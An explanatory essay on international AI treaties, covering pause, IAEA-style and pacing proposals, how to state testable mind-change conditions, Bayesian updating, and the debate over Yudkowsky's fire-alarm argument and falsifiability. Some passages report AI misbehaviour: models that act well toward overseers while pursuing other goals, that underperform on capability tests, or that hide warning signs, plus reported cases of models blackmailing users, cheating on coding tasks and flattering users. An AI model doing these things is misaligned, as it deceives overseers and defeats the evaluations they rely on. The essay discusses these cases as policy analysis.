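# What would change the minds of supporters and opponents of international AI treaties

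## The dispute over international AI rules and who takes part

International AI rules are agreements between states about whether, how and how fast anyone may develop the most advanced AI. No binding agreement yet limits how powerful a system a country may build. Scientists, company heads, campaigners and governments have argued since 2023 over whether there should be one. The argument has grown more urgent as AI systems have begun to do part of the research that produces more capable ones, a process called recursive self-improvement.

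Some people in this dispute have publicly stated a mind-change condition, meaning evidence or an event that would make them reverse their position. For example, an opponent of treaties might say they would accept one once inspectors could find a hidden data center, and a campaigner might name the safety result that would end the campaign. These conditions help outsiders judge whether new facts could settle any part of the dispute.

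### The proposals

The most far-reaching proposal is a treaty that would ban the training of AI systems above some level, or pause it temporarily or indefinitely. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) proposed that every member state of the United Nations sign a treaty under which nobody could train a general AI system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, without a guarantee that it was safe. PauseAI counts a system as more powerful if it has more than a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, or is likely to exceed GPT-4's abilities. The limit on operations is a compute threshold, an amount of computation at which a rule begins to apply, and the limit on abilities is a capability threshold. Developers passed GPT-4 long ago, so the same text would now stop nearly all work on new leading models.

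People who favor a pause in AI development often mean different things by it. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of a 2023 online debate, sorts the versions by when the pause would start and what would end it. One would start immediately and last six months. Another would start just before dangerous AI arrives and last about as long as the West's lead over China allows. A third would last until governments have set up a regulator, and the most severe would have no set end.

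A second proposal is an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. The new agency would inspect or license the most advanced AI work in a similar way. The main difference from a ban is that the agency could approve work as well as refuse it. PauseAI wants to combine the two, with a pause treaty that includes an agency to approve large training runs and releases.

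Reciprocal limits on AI between the United States and China would need only two signatures. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts have suggested a deal like those of nuclear arms control, with constraints on both countries and verification (ways for each side to check that the other complies). Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. The two governments have agreed to much less so far. In September 2026 they agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue to follow, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that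 military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither agreement limits how capable an AI system either country may build.

Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, made an early, related proposal that developers test their models for dangerous abilities and stop work together when one fails. The fullest recent plan is *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) by Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic. It has three steps. First, companies give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, much as banks sometimes house government supervisors. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, which would require government help. Third, the democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify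 compliance. Amodei says the steps need not come strictly in that order.

The remaining option is to have no international regime. At a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Donald Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). This position is compatible with national laws and even with narrow bilateral arrangements such as the incident channel.

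### Timeline

- October 2017: Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, publishes *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*.
- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes an open letter asking for a six-month pause.
- May 2023: OpenAI's leaders propose an IAEA-style agency for superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.
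- November 2023: Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit.
- July 2026: Employees of the leading AI companies publish a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier".
- 12 September 2026: The four biggest AI companies endorse slower development, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.
- 23 September 2026: US lawmakers unveil a bill for a permanent ban on superintelligence, the subject of Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.
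- 26 September 2026: The United States and China announce their AI incident channel.
- 19 November 2026: Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, meet in Shenzhen, as described by Xiong (2026), in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*.
- 30 November 2026: Amodei discloses a delay in training Anthropic's next model, reported by Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

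### The camps

Pause and treaty advocates think that nobody yet knows how to keep a superintelligent system safe and that learning how will take longer than the current race allows. One of them, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that very low risk requires many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so such a slowdown probably needs an international deal.

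Proponents of an IAEA-style agency want AI development to continue under permanent international inspection, mainly because they believe the benefits are too large to give up and the most powerful systems are too dangerous to leave to their makers' judgment. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed the idea with two colleagues in 2023.

Accelerationists hold that AI should advance as fast as possible with few rules. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave the best-known statement of this view in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), where he argues that slowing AI down leads to deaths that faster progress could have prevented.

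American competition hawks judge AI policy mainly by whether it keeps the United States ahead of China. Trump has said that beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The hawks see a limit that binds American companies as an advantage for Chinese ones.

Chinese officials and scholars advocate coordination and criticize American technology controls. President Xi Jinping has called on China and the United States to prevent AI security risks together and keep the technology under human control. A scholarly assessment published by Fudan University (2026) finds the long-term prospects for such cooperation promising. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators say further American curbs would only push Chinese companies toward self-sufficiency.

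Some AI safety researchers oppose a pause because they expect it to increase the danger from AI. Nora Belrose, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2023 that a pause would move work to less careful laboratories and countries. She also argued that it would deprive researchers of advanced models they need to study alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend).

These camps overlap considerably. PauseAI belongs to the first two. Amodei is a safety advocate and, by the definition above, close to a competition hawk. Semafor reported that in January 2026 he wrote that democracies must outpace autocracies, and that he supported controls on chip exports to China, research into safe AI and transparency rules. By November he was asking for legal speed limits on the use of AI to build better AI. Yet *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a pause "both infeasible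 and undesirable", partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Someone with these views could change their mind on one question but not the other, so a camp's name is a poor guide to what would change a particular member's mind.

### The beliefs a position can rest on

People's views on international AI rules usually depend on several separate beliefs, including how capable they expect AI to become and how soon. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models then could not act coherently in the world, and researchers would have learned little from the extra time. Someone who expects progress to stall has as little reason to want a treaty now as Amodei had then.

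A separate dispute concerns how dangerous capable systems will be. Belrose saw developers' success in getting language models to refuse harmful requests as a sign that alignment was going fairly well. Others replied that a model might behave well toward people with power over it while pursuing other goals, and that this success would then prove nothing. Both sides expected the models to improve, but they disagreed about what people can infer about a strong model from good behavior in a weak one.

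A third disagreement is over whether rivals would comply, and both sides draw on the same history. Gerald Monroe, who commented on Belrose's essay, thought a pause was impossible, citing the many countries that built nuclear weapons. David Manheim, who had proposed a regulator for AI, pointed to arms treaties that worked and to the countries that never built nuclear weapons. He later conceded that the comparison had persuaded him a full moratorium would be harder than he had argued.

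Verification is a separate problem from compliance, because a government may intend to keep its word and have no way to prove it. PauseAI proposes to verify compliance by tracking chips, monitoring energy use, inspecting data centers and chip factories, and rewarding whistleblowers. It also admits that training gets cheaper every year and that a dangerous system might one day need only consumer hardware. A person could therefore think that verification is feasible in 2026 but will be hopeless by 2040.

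The last belief is about the losses and dangers a regime would itself create. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the construction of AI data centers as the most expensive infrastructure bet in history, which gives investors and governments a large stake in its continuing. Chips would also keep improving during a short halt, so developers might leap ahead when it ends instead of advancing in small steps that researchers can study. Matthew Barnett, another participant in the 2023 debate, warned that temporary bans tend to become permanent. Astral Codex Ten estimates about a 20% chance that AI destroys the world, but a more than 50% chance that a world without AI ends in catastrophe or steep decline within a century. The second number is a guess about a hundred years of politics and biology, but it explains how someone can take the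 danger of AI seriously and still want only short, carefully designed pauses.

What would change someone's mind may concern any of these beliefs. Lifland wants the United States to pause first and then negotiate with China, and he would resume development only if the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race regardless. That condition concerns a rival's conduct, so an opponent could not meet it with a safety test or other good news about alignment, though if the news were good enough it could remove his reason for pausing at all. Another supporter of the same pause might give it up because AI progress had stalled, or because researchers had shown how to make powerful systems safe. A third might give it up after learning that inspectors could not find secret training runs, or that enforcement was leading toward war.

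Manheim concluded from the 2023 debate that the vast majority of the disagreements were about predictions rather than values. If he is right, evidence could eventually bring many people on both sides into agreement. But nearly everyone in that debate already thought AI could be dangerous and cared about the distant future, so his conclusion applies better to Belrose and Barnett than to an official whose first aim is national advantage.

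### Kinds of evidence about what would change a mind

Theoretical arguments can show which observations a view rules out, and so what should count against it, but not that anyone who holds the view would change their mind.

Campaign texts show what a group is willing to demand in public, but they are weak evidence of what each signer believes. Thousands of people signed the pause letter of March 2023, including many participants in the debate later that year, yet the debate's organizers could not find anyone to argue for the six-month pause it requested. Signers had used a compromise text to express support for different positions. The "Pacing the Frontier" statement of July 2026 has the same weakness. More than 1,200 employees signed it. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the statement does not ask for a stop or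 a pause. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed it, went further and said that survival depends on coordinating to slow the race.

In interviews and other public statements, people give their own reasons, often in more detail than any joint letter does. But they lose nothing by saying what would change their minds, and hardly anyone asks them years later to honor what they said.

Official positions show what governments will defend publicly, but not what their leaders privately think, and two governments may describe the same meeting differently. According to China's foreign ministry, Trump called for cooperation on superintelligence while in Shenzhen, during the same visit in which he spoke against global regulation. The ministry's account described no specific safety mechanism, but the next day Bessent told an interviewer about the agreement on military decisions.

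In structured studies, such as surveys, forecasting exercises and joint work between opponents, researchers can ask everyone the same questions and measure how far opinions move, but the volunteers may not resemble the people who negotiate treaties. A person's past predictions can show whether they revised a view after a wrong prediction, but a good or bad record on ordinary forecasts is weak evidence about a catastrophe that has never happened.

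Later conduct reveals more than any of these when it means giving up money or a competitive lead, because people seldom do that for a belief they do not hold, but the size of the sacrifice needs measuring. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei describing this as very substantial when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland and his colleagues estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, a figure they think is slightly too low. Both assessments can be right, since the company's other research continues in the meantime. The delay is decent evidence that Anthropic will give up something for safety, but much weaker evidence that it has moved toward the pause its chief executive still rejects.

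## What makes a stated condition testable

A statement of what would change someone's mind is useful to outsiders only if they can later tell whether the condition was met and whether the speaker's position ever depended on it. A condition that allows this is specific, symmetric, dated, observable in time to act on, and tied to a named change of policy. Philosophers, decision analysts and forecasters developed most of these criteria for other purposes.

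### Where the criteria come from

The idea that a serious claim must risk being wrong comes mainly from the philosopher Karl Popper. In *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1957) looked back on work he had begun in 1919 and argued that a scientific theory must rule out some observations. People can find confirmations for nearly any theory if they look for them, so he counted only those that came from risky predictions. Today in Science History quotes his remark that irrefutability is "not a virtue of a theory (as people often think) but a vice". Popper was judging theories, however, and a position on a treaty also includes values and estimates of cost. Someone can hold a testable view of how dangerous AI is without saying what they would do about it, so a condition also needs to include a change of policy.

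Decision analysts check whether a question is specific by imagining a clairvoyant, whom Ronald Howard described as a person who knows every future newspaper and instrument reading but has no judgment. An event is well defined if the clairvoyant could say whether it happened without asking what the question meant. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) compares two questions about a coming recession. The clairvoyant could say whether investment in AI data centers will plateau or contract within six months, but not whether the economy will "show signs of weakness".

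Some proposals leave the definition to a designated body. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* (2024) would let the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States, China and other countries decide when AI has come too close to escaping human control. A reader complained that this postponed the crucial details. The complaint is fair, but naming who decides is still better than naming no one, because opponents then know whose decision to wait for.

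If a prediction has no date, the person who made it never has to admit that it failed. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, describe two common defenses of forecasters who seem to have been wrong: the event almost happened, or it will happen eventually. They also note that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%. They propose reputational bets, in which opposing camps agree before they see the data how each result would change their confidence. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* instead imagines a rule from 2020 under which AI development would pause if a model showed what looked like deceptive behavior. It argues that models have since met triggers of this kind or nearly so, and concludes that companies should pause. But a trigger written afterwards can be chosen because it has already been met.

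Some strong evidence would come too late to be useful, or will almost certainly never come. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, compare two possible warnings of nuclear extinction. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would raise the risk greatly but is extremely unlikely, while a naval skirmish in the South China Sea is much more likely but would barely raise it. The most useful questions are about events between these extremes. An opponent of AI treaties who would reconsider only after an AI system had killed a million people has named a specific event, but one that would come too late for a treaty to prevent those deaths.

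Double crux is a method for finding a condition that two opponents share. The Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning, developed it, and *Double Crux* (Sabien, 2017) explains how it works. Two people who disagree about a claim A look for a statement B such that both would accept A if B were true and reject A if B were false. For instance, A might be that middle school students should wear uniforms, and B that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge one another by their clothes. Finding B is progress even before anyone checks it, because the two people now agree on what the answer depends on. B is equivalent to A only given what the two people already believe, which answers one reader's objection that B is logically equivalent to A and so cannot explain anything. B is also usually easier to investigate than A.

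The evidence that double crux works is thin. One group of readers who tried it reported moderate success, and another reader suspected that it helps mainly by giving people something to do besides trying to win. Sabien's later handbook chapter has the status "Preliminary/tentative". Researchers have since asked people on opposing sides of the AI debate for their cruxes more systematically.

Under an if-then commitment, if an AI model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer must delay release or further development until they are. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In his main example, X is the ability to advise a malicious novice so well that the person would have a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky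 suggests that "substantial" could mean more than 10%, and that the novice might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. If a model had this ability, the developer could release it only in ways that reliably kept such advice from determined users, and would have to store it where terrorists were highly unlikely to obtain it.

If-then commitments suit people who disagree about when the danger will come. Someone who expects the capability next year expects the safeguards to be required then too, while someone who thinks it will never appear expects little to be required beyond testing. In a follow-up that December, Karnofsky (2024) reported significant interest from industry leaders and governments. But the commitment covers only what happens if the capability appears. Its supporters need not say what they would conclude if years went by without it, so an if-then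 commitment can be specific, observable and tied to a policy without being symmetric or setting a date.

### Why conditions have to be symmetric

Symmetry follows from probability theory. Take a claim H, for example that AI will cause a catastrophe unless governments restrain it, and a possible observation E. Since E will either happen or not, the present probability of H is an average of its two possible later values, weighted by how likely each outcome is:

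P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

Here P(H | E) is the probability that H is true, given E. Someone's current belief in H is a weighted average of what it would be after seeing E and after not seeing E. So if seeing E would raise their belief in H, not seeing E must lower it.

In *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, Yudkowsky (2007) illustrates a violation of this rule with the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631. Judges took an evil life as proof that the accused woman was a witch, but they also took a good life as proof, because witches supposedly try to appear virtuous. Once she was in prison, they treated both fear and calm as proof of her guilt. They would have reached the same verdict without these observations.

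The possible rise and the possible fall in confidence need not be equally large. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes someone who is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election and is about to open the newspaper. This person has a 99% chance of becoming slightly more confident and a 1% chance of dropping to zero, so the expected change is zero.

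Carlsmith uses the same rule to derive a limit on how much people can expect their own worries to grow. People should see at most a one-in-x chance that the probability they assign to something will become x times as high. A skeptic who puts AI catastrophe at 1% should therefore see at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10%. If the skeptic expects the next few models to be frightening, the 1% is already too low. The limit also applies to people who are nearly certain of doom. Someone at 99.99% should see at most a 1% chance of ever falling to 99%. Carlsmith also recalls a worried person saying in 2018 that they would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical ones for comfort, which breaks the rule in the same way as the witch trials did.

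A belief can still be more likely to rise than to fall. In an example that Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, people in a boat think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, and a 10% chance that any such waterfall is big enough to kill them, so their risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile downstream will say so. They will probably see no sign, and their risk will then rise to 10%. Similarly, some AI skeptics can reasonably expect to become a little more worried as the technology advances, before they learn that it was safe.

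### A worked example

Whether new evidence should change someone's position also depends on the policy's downsides. Suppose a treaty would halve the chance of catastrophe, but its downsides are as bad as adding 8 percentage points to that chance. The treaty is worth supporting when the chance of catastrophe without it is above 16%, because halving that chance then removes more than 8 percentage points.

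Suppose a warning sign, E, has a 60% chance of appearing within two years if AI is dangerous (if it would cause a catastrophe without a treaty) and a 20% chance if it is not. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, is easiest to use with odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. Seeing E multiplies the odds of danger by 60/20, or 3, and not seeing it within two years multiplies them by 40/80, or one half.

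A skeptic who initially puts the risk at 10% has odds of 1 to 9. If E appears, the odds rise to 3 to 9, or 25%, and the skeptic switches to supporting the treaty. If E does not appear, the odds fall to 1 to 18, or about 5%. An advocate who initially puts the risk at 40% has odds of 2 to 3. Without E, these fall to 1 to 3, or 25%, and the advocate still supports the treaty. If a second, independent sign of the same strength also fails to appear, the odds fall to 1 to 6, or about 14%, and the advocate stops supporting the treaty.

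| | Skeptic | Advocate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate of the risk | 10% | 40% |
| Own estimate of the chance that E appears | 24% | 36% |
| Risk if E appears | 25% | 67% |
| Risk if E does not appear | 5% | 25% |
| Risk if two independent signs do not appear | 3% | 14% |
| Change in odds needed to cross 16% | 1.7 times higher | 3.5 times lower |

Unequal conditions can be honest, even if they may seem unfair. One sign can convert the skeptic even though its absence would not change the advocate's position. Both apply the same rule to the same evidence, and they differ only in how far from the threshold they started. The advocate should still admit that the missing sign lowered the estimate from 40% to 25%, and say what else would bring it below 16%. Similarly, if E appears and a second sign then does not, the skeptic's estimate falls back to 14% and the skeptic should stop supporting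 the treaty.

The person who learns more is not always the one who switches. Dai and colleagues measure a crux by its value of information, the average amount of uncertainty that its answer would remove:

Value of information = H(p) − P(E) × H(p after E) − P(not E) × H(p after no E)

Here H is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty in bits, equal to −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). Finding out about E gives the advocate about 0.12 bits of information and the skeptic about 0.05, but only the skeptic might act differently as a result.

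Real opponents would probably dispute the 60% and the 20% as well. An advocate might think that dangerous AI would hide the warning sign, and so put its chance of appearing at only 25% if AI is dangerous. This advocate's estimate would then fall from 40% to only 38% if E did not appear, but it would rise to only 45% if E did, so the advocate could not present E's appearance as strong proof.

A condition is untestable if no sequence of observations could meet it. With signs as informative as E, an advocate who started at 95% would cross the threshold after seven of them had failed to appear. Carlsmith mentions a skeptic, David Thorstad, who once put the risk at one in five million, and even from there thirteen sightings would be enough. An advocate who says that no number of missing signs would matter may be completely certain of the danger, or may think the signs equally likely whether or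 not AI is dangerous, in which case seeing them would not be evidence of danger either. Critics often accuse people who predict an AI catastrophe of being in this position. The only other possibility is that the advocate's position does not depend on the risk at all, for instance because they think it wrong to build superintelligence even if it is safe. That is a legitimate view, but they should not present it as a conclusion from evidence.

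### From a vague condition to a usable one

An opponent of treaties might promise to support one "if AI became really dangerous". Almost anyone could agree to that, including people who would never concede that AI had become that dangerous. Making the promise testable takes six steps.

1. Name an event. "Really dangerous" might become "if an AI model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon". Someone who mainly fears losing control of AI would choose a different event.
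2. Satisfy the clairvoyant. "Novice" becomes a person with a college education, six months and no relevant expertise, and "could guide" becomes a success rate above 10%.
3. Make the event observable. Nobody can let volunteers build real weapons, but Karnofsky suggests laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest parts of the work, with a pathogen that cannot spread between people. A control group would work without the model. Success at such tasks would suggest that the capability was near, and Karnofsky recommends acting at that point to leave a buffer.
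4. Name a judge and a date.
5. Name the policy. "Support a treaty" could mean anything from a reporting channel to a permanent ban.
6. Say what a negative result would mean, and what would follow if nobody ran the test.

The result is much longer than the original promise:

> I oppose an AI treaty today, but a trial by Britain's AI Security Institute could change my mind. In the trial, novices would attempt a harmless stand-in for the hardest steps of making a biological weapon, some with a leading AI model and some without. I will publicly support a treaty that requires an international license to train more capable models if the institute reports by 31 December 2028 that more than 10% of the novices with the model succeeded, and that their success rate was at least twice that of the novices without it. If the institute runs the trial on the leading models and does not get this result, that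 is evidence against the treaty. If there is no trial, neither side may count its absence as evidence.

The last sentence is there because failing to find something is evidence of its absence only if somebody has looked. The usual example, which *Absence of Evidence* also uses, is the unicorn. People have explored most of the world's land, so the lack of sightings is evidence that unicorns don't exist. The second-to-last sentence would be a real concession from an advocate who signed the same text, but not from this speaker, because a negative result favors the position they already hold.

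### Two objections

The first worry is that precise conditions can be gamed. A company that knows about the 10% threshold could train its model to do badly on those laboratory tasks, and a campaigner could choose a condition that is sure to be met. Honest testers can also get the wrong answer. The Carnegie Endowment primer warns that a model may show no dangerous ability until someone prompts it differently, trains it further or gives it better tools, while another may pass a test only because it memorized similar tasks. The primer proposes having skilled researchers try hard to draw out a model's abilities, keeping test material off the public web and acting before the capability is clearly present.

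These remedies only reduce the problem. But a vague condition is even easier to game than a test, because the speaker can simply reinterpret it, whereas a company has to tamper with the test and might get caught. Exceptions need to be as precise as the conditions they modify. Karnofsky allows for an escape clause that would free a company from its commitments if a rival with no commitments was close to building a more capable model. The clause is reasonable, but unless someone defines "close", the company can decide for itself when it applies.

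The other objection is that a reasonable view of AI may rest on hundreds of small pieces of evidence, none of which could overturn it alone. *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* defends people whose concern about AI grows gradually. A comment on *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* shows how small the steps can be. Someone who sees a 50% chance of doom, spread evenly over the next ten years and zero afterwards, would lower that estimate by only about a tenth of a percentage point in a typical uneventful week. No single week could change this person's mind, but in the treaty example above, the steps would add up to bring the estimate below 16% after slightly more than eight years. "No catastrophe within eight years and two months" is therefore a valid dated condition, but of little use to anyone who must decide sooner.

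Grouping the evidence works better than waiting. Sabien lets people say they have "eight co-cruxes of which any five are sufficient". Karger and colleagues recommend clusters of early warning signs that each correlate strongly with the eventual outcome but only weakly with one another. Suppose the skeptic and the advocate from the example agree on eight independent signs, each as informative as E. If four or more appear, the skeptic's estimate rises to at least 36% and both support the treaty. If two or fewer appear, the advocate's estimate falls below 9% and both oppose it. They still disagree only if exactly three appear, which has a 12% chance if AI is dangerous and a 15% chance if it is not.

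The calculation depends heavily on the signs being independent. Eight alarming test results from one laboratory using the same flawed method would deserve little more weight than a single result. Good signs are also hard to choose. Dai and colleagues asked eight language models to propose cruxes for 293 questions from a prediction market, then measured how far the market price moved when each was settled. Even the strongest models they tested, now several months old, only narrowly beat a baseline with random timing. Some dangers may also build up through so many minor incidents that nobody can list the signs in advance. Karnofsky thinks if-then commitments are a poor fit for such dangers and that people may do better to watch for them and respond as they develop.

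## Whether predictions of AI catastrophe can be tested before it happens

People who promise to support an AI treaty once the danger is clear assume that it will become clear early enough to act. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, argued in 2017 that it would not. His critics answer that if nobody can check for a danger in advance, the theory that predicts it is flawed.

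### The fire alarm argument

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky addressed people who thought it was too early to work on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental work a human can. They proposed to start when AGI was closer. He pointed out that their plan relied on a future signal, and that nobody had said what it would be.

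Yudkowsky began with real fire alarms, which are poor evidence of fire. He could not remember an alarm ever sending him out of a building that was on fire. Smoke coming from under a door is better evidence, yet people often hesitate when they see it and leave when they hear an alarm. He attributes this to common knowledge. Everyone hears the alarm and knows that the others heard it too, so nobody looks foolish by leaving.

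His evidence comes from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled out a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported it. Of those who sat with two actors pretending not to care, only 10% did. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. If each student had independently had the same 75% chance of reporting it, someone would have done so in about 98% of the groups, rather than in three of the eight.

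Yudkowsky's next premise is that even leading experts often fail to see a breakthrough coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky argues that experts who cannot see how to do something feel the same whether it is fifty years away or two. Most experts are also outside the leading project, so they know less than the people who will make the breakthrough.

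Researchers also tend to judge the future by how hard their work is today, although their tools keep improving. Yudkowsky estimated that by 2017 one graduate student could do in a week almost anything the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier.

Yudkowsky once tested such judgments at a conference, where most of a panel of famous AI researchers had agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them for the least impressive thing that they were very confident nobody could do in the next two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other named a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, a test in which a computer has to work out what a pronoun refers to. The best score then was 50% to 60%, and within a few months someone had reached about 70%. Yudkowsky concluded that the panel had no real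 model of progress, because people who can use a model to rule things out for ten years should easily be able to rule something out for two.

He found more evidence of guesswork in a survey of 352 AI researchers. Those asked when there would be an even chance of machines being able to do every occupation said 121 years on average, while those asked about every "task" said 44. The first group had just estimated dates for a series of single occupations, and commenters on the essay offered the less damning explanation that it may have put "all occupations" later to be consistent with those answers.

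Yudkowsky concluded that any sign short of AGI itself will remain arguable. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people mostly learned that chess needs less intelligence than they had thought. Skeptics can say the same after every later success, and sometimes they will be right. He therefore expected signs of AGI, but none that everyone would accept ten, five or even two years ahead. He also doubted that institutions which ignored a distant danger would respond well to an uncertain sign of a near one.

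Yudkowsky suggests that readers check their motives by imagining that everyone on Earth agreed that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years, and agreed on the right response. Readers who would feel much more comfortable acting in that world are worried about what other people think, and more evidence about AI will not help.

### How well the argument has held up

A student in the smoke experiment who sees two calm companions has some evidence that the smoke is harmless, so the student may be drawing a sensible conclusion rather than avoiding embarrassment. Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, raised similar doubts in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021). She questioned whether real alarms work mainly by making it socially safe to leave. She also argued that groups often act on a danger without any single event that everyone accepts as an alarm, and that people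 can look for other ways to get a hesitating group to act. If she is right, the lack of an AGI alarm matters much less than Yudkowsky thought.

Another weakness is that he chose his historical examples because the experts were wrong. They show that an expert like Fermi can fail to foresee a breakthrough three years away, but they don't show how often this happens.

One commenter observed that people obey fire alarms partly because schools drilled them to, and suggested that society could likewise pick a somewhat arbitrary AI advance and practice responding to it. If-then commitments attempt this. Yudkowsky had predicted that any two people proposing an alarm would name completely different ones. Such disagreement is a serious problem for a treaty, but negotiators solve similar problems whenever they agree on one number out of many defensible ones.

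Events since 2017 fit his forecast that people would keep disagreeing. Linford (2026) reported in *Inside the labs, the doom consensus cracks* that in September 2026, staff at OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind called warnings of extinction vague. Two months later, Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, described asking at a book talk why activists worried about extinction and protesters against data centers had so little to do with each other, and hearing the audience laugh.

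A forecast that no sign will persuade everyone is almost sure to come true, because hardly anything persuades everyone. A treaty needs fewer people to agree. If two presidents and a few company heads accept a sign, it may not matter that others don't. A more useful forecast would be that no sign will persuade enough people to act, but that forecast has been less accurate. The four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development in September 2026 without waiting for a consensus. Yudkowsky had also imagined the heads of major AI groups dismissing talk of extinction until the very end, though he said he had made up the scenario for illustration.

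The fire alarm argument is mainly about how soon AGI will arrive. Someone could accept all of it and still think AGI will be harmless, so it is not a reply to critics who say the danger itself is untestable.

### The demand for a testable hypothesis

Marc Andreessen's 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* called the position of people who predict an AI catastrophe unscientific. He asked what their testable hypothesis was, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that AI was entering a danger zone.

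*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), makes the most detailed version of the charge. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and Barnett also took part in the 2023 debate about a pause. The paper responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president. The book argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would have preferences that nobody chose, and would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. *More Was Possible*, a review of the book in Asterisk, traces its basic story to online writing from 2005 to 2008, long before today's language models.

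Barnett and colleagues want theories of AI catastrophe to make predictions about the weaker systems that already exist, and call a theory that makes none "functionally unfalsifiable". They say it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof. In the chapter on why AI would acquire the wrong goals, they found an 800-word conversation between two aliens and over 1,400 words about an imaginary company, but practically no research on real models.

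The book's online appendix does discuss real models, including some that blackmailed people or chose to let someone die in invented scenarios, one that cheated on programming tasks and one that called itself "MechaHitler". It also mentions a chatbot that flattered its users excessively and others that drove users to delusion or suicide. Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI with alien drives would behave just this way. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this behavior is recognizably human and rare.

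Barnett and colleagues' reply has a similar flaw to the one they criticize. A theory of "human drives" could explain almost anything, because people have committed nearly every kind of misconduct that an AI could commit with words or a computer. The best candidates for alien behavior are the bizarre responses that models give to specially designed hostile prompts. They set these aside because they see no reason to expect a superintelligence to face such prompts, and they never say what an alien drive would look like.

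Barnett and colleagues also argue that everyday experience counts against Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Millions of people use AI in situations that never came up in its training, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a chatbot's friendliness very weak evidence, because its makers trained it until it acted that way. Barnett and colleagues compare this reasoning to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. The comparison is only partly fair, because people have long experience of coworkers, who almost never poison anyone, and because nobody trained the coworker to act friendly regardless of motive.

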